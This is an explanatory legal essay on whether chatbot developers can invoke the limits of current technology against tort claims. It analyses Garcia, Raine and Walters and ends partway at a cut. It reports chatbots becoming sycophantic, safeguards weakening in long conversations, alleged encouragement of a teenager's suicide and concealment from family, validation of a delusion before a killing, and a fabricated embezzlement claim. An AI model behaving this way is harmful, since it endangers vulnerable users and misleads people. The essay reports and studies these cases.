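# Can AI developers escape liability for chatbot harms by citing the limits of current technology?

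## What does it mean to say that a chatbot's harm could not have been prevented?

The US Congressional Research Service defines a chatbot as a program that simulates human conversation by generating responses to a user's prompts. Chatbots have existed for about sixty years, but recent ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are very large statistical models of text. People who came to harm after using these chatbots, and the families of some who died, are suing the companies that make them. They rely mostly on tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury.

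AI companies can argue in their defense that nobody yet knows how to build a chatbot that never gives a dangerous reply, which may well be true. But the claim that a harm "could not have been prevented" can mean several things, and a court would need different evidence for each. Telling these meanings apart requires knowing roughly how developers make chatbots and what a claimant must prove.

### How developers build and run a chatbot

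Developers begin by collecting, cleaning and filtering an immense amount of text. In pre-training, they run this text through the model, which repeatedly predicts the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random, but they improve over millions of sentences as the training procedure makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

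The result is a base model, which continues text but does not really answer anyone. Ask the GPT-4 base model to write a story about a princess, OpenAI (2023) explained, and it may simply finish the sentence: "who loves horses". It also has no safeguards against violent or hateful output. (A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a chatbot causing harm, whether training, a filter, an age check, a session limit or referral to human help.)

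A second round of training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can talk to. People write sample answers and rate the model's own attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its faults, comes from this stage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is false or harmful. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

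The product the public uses includes more than the model. The developer adds standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages, and other companies that build products on the same model can add their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an order of authority for cases where these conflict: some of OpenAI's rules bind everyone, while others are defaults that a business customer or user may change. Other programs run alongside the model. By August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT was trained to steer users who spoke of self-harm towards help, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) blocked replies that went against that training, and users in very long sessions were prompted to take a break. Developers layer safeguards in this way because any one of them can fail. The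 *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy "defence-in-depth".

A chatbot usually runs on computers that the developer controls, and the developer keeps changing it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. It finished rolling out the sycophantic update on a Friday, changed the standing instructions late on Sunday night to soften the effect, and began restoring the older version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A chatbot developer can alter the product for everyone in a day or so, while a carmaker that finds a fault has to get millions of owners to bring their cars in. Because the product can change so quickly, a claimant has to establish which version was running on the day of the injury.

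### Why answers vary, and why nobody can point to the faulty line

In traditional software, the same input gives the same output, and the programmers' code fully defines the behaviour. *Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) contrasts this with generative AI, whose output is probabilistic and whose inner workings people cannot easily interpret. If a billing program overcharges a customer, an engineer can look for the rule that caused the error. A language model's code mostly does arithmetic on billions or trillions of weights, which no engineer wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

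Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model. But Barez and colleagues report that most current tracing methods explain how a model arrived at a single word or word fragment, and that behaviour over a long stretch of text remains hard to explain. The explanations are often incomplete. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) also point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that harmful behaviour can arise even when the model never trained on any one problematic text.

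The variation has two sources. The first is deliberate randomness. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can turn this off by always taking the most probable word, but the answers still vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. A server handles many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which word is chosen. Engineers can remove this cause by fixing the order of the additions, though this slows the model somewhat. An expert who replays a conversation for a lawsuit may therefore get a different reply from the one the injured person read, so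 it is important to have the original record.

A developer's inability to explain a chatbot's behaviour does not settle whether it could have prevented a given harm. A filter can block a dangerous reply even if nobody knows why the model produced it. Barez and colleagues also note that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee control over it.

### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, so it depends on what the developer knew, tested, and decided. Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless. The classic American statement of strict liability is section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed in 1965. CALI's *Product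 Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free casebook for law students, prints the text and notes that the vast majority of states have adopted it. Under section 402A, a seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care".

Strict liability does not cover every injury, so it does not necessarily rule out a defense based on the limits of technology. People can get hurt by products that work exactly as they should, as Open Casebook, another set of teaching materials, points out. The claimant still has to show a defect, an injury, and a causal link between them. There must also be a product. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

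The Third Restatement, of 1998, divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as one bottle in a batch with a crack in the glass.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, shared by every copy, that makes it unacceptably dangerous.
- A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings. It gives rise to a claim for failure to warn: not telling users of a risk that the maker knew or should have known.

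Chatbot suits tend to rely on design and warning claims. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* found nearly identical claims of defective design, failure to warn, and negligence in two of them. A harmful reply seems to fit the design category better than the manufacturing one, because the model was working as built when it produced the reply, and the same weights serve a great many users. One could argue that the reply is more like a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, because the developer never intended it.

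These definitions make the limits of technology relevant. Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative could have "reduced or avoided" the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The rule for warnings has the same structure. So even when being careful is no defense, a developer can still contest whether the risk was foreseeable and whether a safer alternative existed. How far courts follow the Third Restatement on design is disputed.

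Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. The claimant usually has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defect or carelessness. With a chatbot, that means asking what a person in distress would have done if the screen had shown something else.

The outcome can also depend on the difference between a claimant failing to prove a case and a defendant proving a defence. *Ford v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Texas case that CALI reprints, illustrates the first. A driver said that the rear axle assembly of his new pickup had come apart and made him crash; Ford said that the crash had broken the assembly. The jury believed the driver and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had never asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. That was an element of the driver's claim, so he had to prove it, and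 Ford did not need to prove the truck sound.

To rely on a defence, the defendant must prove a fact that excuses it, even if the claimant has already proved their case. Whoever carries the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the claimant must show that a safer chatbot was possible, a developer can win by pointing to a gap in the claimant's evidence. If the law treats the lack of a safer design as a defence, the developer must prove that none was possible. Europe's development-risks defence also puts the burden on the maker, who must prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered.

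### Four arguments that sound like one

A developer who cites the limits of technology may be making any of these arguments:

1. Unknown risk: nobody could have known that the chatbot might cause this kind of harm.
2. No known fix: people knew of the risk, but nobody knew how to prevent it.
3. Excessive cost: a fix existed, but it would have cost too much money or made the chatbot much less useful.
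4. Common practice: nobody else in the industry did better.

Lawyers often use "state of the art", the best knowledge or technology available at a given time, for both of the first two. This can cause confusion, because a developer can know about a danger without being able to remove it. The fourth is about industry custom, what companies in the same business ordinarily do, which may fall well short of the state of the art.

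A hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Suppose that in June 2025 a woman called Clara, who is out of work and sleeping badly, starts talking to a general-purpose chatbot. On the first evening she writes that she does not want to live, and the reply is sympathetic and includes a crisis line number. She continues the same conversation for three weeks, over many hundreds of messages. The replies become more agreeable and stop including the crisis line. When she writes again about not wanting to live, the reply endorses her view that nothing will get better. That night she injures herself. She survives with permanent damage and sues the developer.

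The failure is realistic. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might refer a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicide but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

If Clara's developer argues that the risk was unknown, the relevant evidence is what researchers had published, and what the company's own testers and users had reported, by June 2025. Whether the risk was known also depends heavily on how narrowly one defines it. The risk that a chatbot might encourage self-harm was on record by 2023, when Henderson and colleagues cited a press report of such a case. The risk that long conversations weaken safeguards is more specific. OpenAI acknowledged it two months after Clara's injury, though its wording,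 "we have learned over time", implies that the company knew earlier without giving a date. Internal emails and test results would probably be more useful to a jury than anything in print.

Evidence for the no-known-fix argument is technical and would come largely from engineers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, based on the company's own tests, which were designed to be difficult. This is good evidence that a partial remedy existed by then. Clara's lawyers would have to show that somebody could have built it eleven months sooner, or point to a cruder measure, such as a session limit or a handover to a human being. They would not have to show a perfect cure if the test is whether an alternative would have reduced the risk.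 Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were no easy or perfect technical fixes, "but there are ways to reduce the risks". A developer who proves only that there was no easy or perfect fix has not answered the claim that the risk could have been reduced. Clara would still have to address causation, which here means whether a better reply or an enforced break would have changed what she did that night.

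If the developer claims that prevention would have involved excessive cost, it would produce figures for engineering time and computing, and for false alarms that affect other users, such as when the system treats a novelist or a nurse as a person in danger. It might add that a hard session limit could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. Clara could cite OpenAI's finding, in the same May 2026 work, that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the added safety context. That finding is evidence about usefulness under one particular measure, but it doesn't address the cost of computing. Her lawyers would also want the company to distinguish a loss of helpful answers from a loss of minutes of use per day.

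Evidence of common practice lies mostly outside the company, in how rival chatbots behaved in June 2025 when a conversation like Clara's ran to hundreds of messages. The developer might note that it trained its chatbot using human ratings, a method OpenAI already called "industry standard" in 2023. Expert witnesses could run long test conversations on competing products, if the June 2025 versions still exist. Proof that every rival failed in the same way would show that the developer was typical, but not that doing better was impossible, since it is quite possible that nobody had tried.

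American procedure allows inconsistent defences, so a developer can plead several of these at once, but the evidence for one tends to undercut another. Records of failed attempts to fix a chatbot's behaviour in long conversations support the defence that no fix was known, but they also prove that the company knew of the risk. If the developer argues that a remedy would have cost too much and produces a memo estimating its price, the memo also proves that someone had a remedy in mind.

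## What have developers argued in court, and what have judges decided so far?

Developers do not appear to have relied much so far on the limits of technology in the injury suits. They argue mainly that the legal rules behind the claims do not apply to chatbots, or that something other than the chatbot caused the injury. No American court appears to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot was defective because of how it talked to a user in crisis. Judges have mostly decided whether and where suits may proceed, so much of what the public knows about these cases comes from allegations untested at trial.

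### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional or real people. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he came to feel he was in love with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. The founders had built an earlier language model while working at Google, which later rehired them.

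The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, including strict liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because any outrageous conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother was not present for it. At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

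The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and that product liability does not apply because the app is a service. Commentators disagree about what Conway decided on product liability. Mealey's (2025) reported in *Judge* that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law". *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026) describes the question as still open. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) takes the middle position that the app is a product so long as the defect arises from its design.

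The wording of the order supports Edwards and colleagues. Conway held that Character A.I. is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She therefore decided whether the app is a product, but only for part of the complaint and on the facts as Garcia alleged them.

Garcia objected both to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide and to the app's features. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked tools for reporting problems, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway treated the features as matters of design. She drew on a Florida trial court's ruling that the Lyft app was a product in a claim that it had distracted a driver. She reasoned that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but that they "were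 only possible because of the alleged design defects".

This distinction between design and expression affects how useful a technical excuse would be. A developer can plausibly argue that nobody knows how to make every reply safe, but it would struggle to say the same about adding a reporting button or stopping a character from typing "Uhm". Conway's approach therefore encourages claimants to focus on design complaints, against which the limits of technology are the weakest defence.

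The fit is imperfect, because filters for indecent content make mistakes and children can get around age checks. An age check alone might also have made no difference to Sewell, since the app was then rated for ages twelve and over. Some faults are also hard to classify as either design or content. A chatbot's sycophancy results from training decisions, which seems like design, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot says.

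Conway's ruling on negligence bears on the argument that a risk was unknown. Florida law imposes a legal duty on anyone whose activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who is in a position to control that risk. Conway found that Garcia had met this test by alleging that the defendants knew of the dangers. Garcia alleged, for instance, that Google declined in 2021 to release the founders' earlier model to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". If a jury had believed this, the defendants could hardly have argued that the general danger was unknowable.

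Judge Conway refused permission in July 2025 to seek an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Kerschner and colleagues report that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He killed himself on 11 April 2025, and that August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a note. It brings claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

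The lawyers plead the design claim under two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives and their costs. On the second test, the lawyers assert that "[s]afer alternatives were both feasible and obvious" and offer several kinds of evidence.

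The Raines' most direct example of a feasible alternative design is OpenAI's own earlier practice. They allege that ChatGPT once refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI then told the model to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". If the Raines can prove this, it is strong evidence of feasibility, because OpenAI had already built and released the alternative. Their lawyers give two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. On either date the rule existed before Adam's death, but the date could matter for causation because he did not become a regular user until September 2024.

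They also point out that ChatGPT still used hard refusals for requests that would infringe copyright. OpenAI could reply that refusing a user a song lyric does very little harm, while cutting off a suicidal person may end the only conversation they are having. But that argument would be about the harm the safeguard might do, and it would concede that OpenAI knew how to build one.

The lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations, alerted his parents or required a handover to human help. They also say the system detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". This figure is less impressive than it sounds because dangerous messages are rare.

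Suppose a filter classifies 99.8% of messages correctly and one message in a thousand really concerns self-harm. Out of a million messages, it would catch about 998 of the 1,000 real ones and wrongly flag about 1,998 others, so two flags in three would be false alarms. That rate of false alarms would be a good reason not to call the police over a single flag, but a poor reason not to show a crisis line. It is also a poor guide to an account with 377 flags, which is much better evidence of danger than any one message.

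OpenAI has said publicly that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines' lawyers call this explanation a "distraction" from the decision to remove the refusal rule, and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. They also use the admission as evidence for their own claims. They argue that an ordinary consumer would not expect safety features to "degrade" in normal use, and that a careful company that knew of the problem would not have kept marketing the product as safe for teenagers.

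OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal, its lawyers denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. They wrote that he had described risk factors going back several years, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and had told the chatbot that people he turned to had ignored him. They added that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

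OpenAI's answer also attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The company relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under eighteen and prohibit self-harm queries, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

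According to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI also argued that Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act bars the claims and that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

None of these accounts mentions a "state of the art" defence or an argument that no safer design was feasible, so OpenAI evidently did not emphasise either. Its full answer may still contain one, since American defendants often list every defence they might want later.

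Of the defences that reporters described, "unforeseeable use" comes closest to the argument that the risk was unknown. This defence is awkward for OpenAI because its terms already prohibited using the product for self-harm, and companies do not usually ban uses they have not foreseen. The testing may help to show that OpenAI took care, but it also suggests that the company regarded mental health as a risk before GPT-4o came out. If the transcripts confirm the hundred referrals, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the system could not recognise that Adam was in danger.

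### The other suits against OpenAI

By early 2026 a dozen suits against OpenAI were pending in different California courts. On 3 February, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate them under one judge. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which was suing over a killing in a separate case. Murphy also paused all twelve cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge was assigned.

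The group, called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases or JCCP 5431, has since grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. As of 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) still called it a central question whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. There is no sign of a ruling on defect.

Coordinated cases can still differ on what was technically possible. The lawyers who petitioned for coordination wrote that their eight original cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. But one of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine and months after OpenAI had announced new protections for teenagers. His family allege that ChatGPT romanticised death through stories of the Stoic philosophers and agreed to help him schedule social media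 posts to appear after he died. Even if OpenAI could show that it had no workable safeguard in April 2025, it would have to make that case separately for April 2026.

Two suits concern the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Soelberg, who then killed himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, and its case is now part of the coordinated group. Soelberg's estate is among the claimants in the second suit, in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to put that suit on hold. The decision was about scheduling two overlapping cases, not about whether ChatGPT was defective. The facts do pose a problem for one of OpenAI's arguments in *Raine*, because the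 conversations were Soelberg's and Adams cannot be blamed for his breach of the terms of use.

The victims were also third parties in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The judge does not appear to have ruled.

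Of the arguments OpenAI has reportedly made in these cases, this one is closest to a claim that the risk was unknown, but it concerns ignorance of one man's plans. A company can know that some users will discuss violence without knowing what a particular user intends, and the Florida rule that Conway applied in *Garcia* is about the general risk. Another judge may be reluctant to extend that rule to a user's crime against strangers.

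Some disputes are about what the company knew about a particular user. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The woman who sued feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. The interim order did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. Blocking an account was clearly possible with existing technology, so the two sides argued about when OpenAI had reason to do it.

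### Why other defences come first

Defendants generally begin with arguments that could end a case before trial. If a judge accepts that the law does not cover chatbots, the developer does not have to hand over internal test results or have its engineers testify. Courts usually cannot decide that early whether a safer design was feasible, because the answer depends on such evidence. If the claimant must prove that a safer design was feasible, the developer may not need to plead infeasibility as a defence at all. The fact that developers have not yet raised the argument is therefore weak evidence that they have given up on it.

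#### Product or service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review. If ChatGPT is a service and not a product, the strict liability claims fail. Judges have disagreed about how to apply this distinction to social media. A California state judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge that year declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product. Conway's order follows the second approach.

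If OpenAI won this point, the negligence claims would still remain. It could then cite the limits of technology in arguing what reasonable care required.

#### Section 230

Section 230 protects online services from civil claims based on publishing third parties' content. Social media companies have often relied on it successfully because their users write the posts. It is harder to apply to a chatbot. The user writes the prompt, and other people wrote most of the model's training text, but the company's own model composes the reply. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that the reply is still someone else's content. Claimants can also counter a Section 230 defense by suing over design features, such as missing age checks, instead of any particular reply.

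#### The First Amendment

In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She relied mainly on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media. Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought the chatbot's output looked similar.

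The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticizes the ruling for "only a cursory analysis", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that it "misses the mark". The law professor Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants "false hope". They may well be right that the issue will look different on appeal, and Judge Conway's wording left that possibility open.

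The speech defence is also hard to combine with a defence based on technical limits. The more a developer insists that it cannot predict or control what its model will write, the harder it is to present the words as the developer's own expression. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem by relying on the rights of users, because a listener's interest in hearing something does not depend on who planned it.

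#### The argument from opacity

National Law Review anticipates a technical argument, suggesting that chatbots might not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs because no specific piece of programming produces a given reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a generative AI system picks some words and not others.

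The opacity of these models would be a serious obstacle if claimants had to identify the faulty part. But most of the alternatives proposed in *Garcia* and *Raine*, such as checking a user's age at sign-up or ending a conversation after repeated flags, do not require anyone to find it. Opacity is a better defense against a demand that developers retrain a model so that it never encourages self-harm, since they may be unable to verify success.

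### Suits over what OpenAI told the public about safety

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another suit, filed by Texas under its consumer protection laws. California sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The claims in all these suits are so far only allegations.

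The main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states stress what the company told parents. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, guardrails that users could easily get around, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers make a similar argument, writing "Not so" in response to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

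The limits of technology are a poor defence to a deception claim. A design claim depends on whether the company could have made a safer product, whereas a deception claim depends on whether what it told people was accurate. Suppose a developer tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, while its engineers know that the safeguards fail in long conversations and don't know how to fix them. The lack of a fix would help the developer defend against a design claim, but in a deception case it would help to prove that the statement was misleading. The developer could have avoided misleading parents by describing the product accurately, which requires no new technology.

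On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC cite the post as an example of misleading the public. Whether it was misleading depends on what OpenAI's tests showed by then, and "mitigate" is weaker than "solve". But if OpenAI argued in a later injury case that nobody knew how to protect vulnerable users in October 2025, it would have to explain why Altman had been so confident.

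Deception claims are harder to prove when they rest on vague praise rather than a specific promise, and some may depend on what the company knew when it made the statement. Private claimants also have to connect the deception to their injury. Conway let Garcia's deception claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real, but noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed the "therapist" characters held licences. State attorneys general usually do not have to prove that a particular person relied on a statement, so they can avoid much of the causation dispute that dominates OpenAI's answer in *Raine*.

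OpenAI may also invoke Section 230 against the states, with some support from a ruling in Google's favor. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge dismissed the claim but allowed the claimants to amend their complaint. The ruling offers OpenAI limited support because other companies made the fraudulent apps in Google's store, while OpenAI's own models generated the replies at issue in the state suits.

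Technical limits could still matter to the parts of these suits that go beyond OpenAI's statements. California also accuses the company of developing models that could put the public at risk, and a separate count in Iowa's suit concerns how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI could try to show on those claims that it did what was possible at the time, and the states could reasonably ask whether it should have released the systems at all.

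## Is it enough to be as careful as the rest of the industry?

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because of expert evidence that every major language model makes mistakes and that OpenAI led the industry in reducing them. The case concerned a false statement about a radio host, and nobody was physically hurt, but it is probably the best example of a developer benefiting from the argument that nobody else did better.

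### How the argument helped OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted in parts of the complaint and received an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and entered only a web address. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet. When Riehl entered the address again, it produced a summary of an embezzlement case that did not exist. After a third attempt, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host who had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. The next day both men entered the same words but could not reproduce the mistake.

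Walters sued for defamation. The court granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning it decided the case without a trial because the undisputed evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a law firm's summary, lists three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had told him it could not open the document and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors. Second, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had suffered no damage, as he admitted under oath.

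The evidence about the industry bore on whether OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The court found that he had not even proved ordinary negligence. Walters offered nothing to rebut OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, who reported that all the major publicly available models could produce such errors, often called hallucinations. White added that OpenAI had gone "to great lengths" to reduce them by training on enormous amounts of data and then fine-tuning with human feedback.

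White also wrote that it was "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every such error. In his view, checking each reply for accuracy in real time was not technically feasible, and trying to do so would undercut the main benefit of a model that writes new text in seconds. OpenAI therefore did cite the limits of technology. It argued that there was no known fix, that attempting one would sacrifice too much usefulness, and that it had followed common practice. It could not easily have argued that the risk was unknown, because its defence relied on having warned people about it.

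Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was itself negligent because OpenAI knew it would hallucinate. The court, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, answered that this rule would impose "a standard of strict liability, not negligence". The court reasoned that a developer operating a language model would face liability for any mistaken output, no matter how much care it took.

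That is a good answer to the argument Walters made. Newspapers also know that they will print some errors, and they are not legally negligent just for publishing. But a claimant can make a narrower argument. Lawyers for Clara, the hypothetical user who injured herself after a three-week conversation, could argue that the developer was careless to let the conversation run that long with no check on the replies. They would not need to argue that the chatbot should have been kept off the market until it never erred. This is an ordinary complaint about a missing precaution, which the Georgia court did not have to consider. The court's objection also does not apply to claimants who openly plead strict liability, as Adam Raine's parents do.

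### Why *Walters* may not help in an injury case

A Georgia trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually good for OpenAI. Only one person read the false statement, and he did not believe it. The media law blog Inforrm describes the result as arguably "a straightforward application of established defamation principles".

The legal test also favoured OpenAI. Georgia measures a publisher's care by the skill and experience that members of its profession normally exercise. OpenAI quoted a Georgia appeal decision that says the standard is "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself". If the profession sets the standard, evidence that a company leads the profession is almost enough to defeat the claim. Ordinary negligence law, which would govern a claim like Clara's, gives industry practice much less weight.

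Even under this test, the court did not have to weigh competing evidence, because Walters had the burden of proof and had not shown what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had failed to use them. Goldman advises anyone else suing a company this large over its core business that "you might want to rebut its experts". Lawyers in the injury suits will try to, and if qualified experts disagree, a judge will usually leave the question to a jury.

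It is also unclear how the court would have treated someone who had been hurt. Walters had told friends about the "massive publicity" the case was bringing him, and ruling against him did not deny compensation to an injured person.

OpenAI's warnings would probably also count for less in an injury case. They worked in *Walters* because defamation depends on whether a reader would take the words as fact. A notice under the text box warned that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Riehl had the real complaint and established within about ninety minutes that the accusation was invented. A notice about factual errors does not warn a lonely teenager that a chatbot may become more agreeable, and less safe, over a long conversation. The teenager may also have nothing to check the chatbot's replies against. Inforrm doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers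 this much weight as people come to trust AI more.

### Why an industry cannot set its own standard

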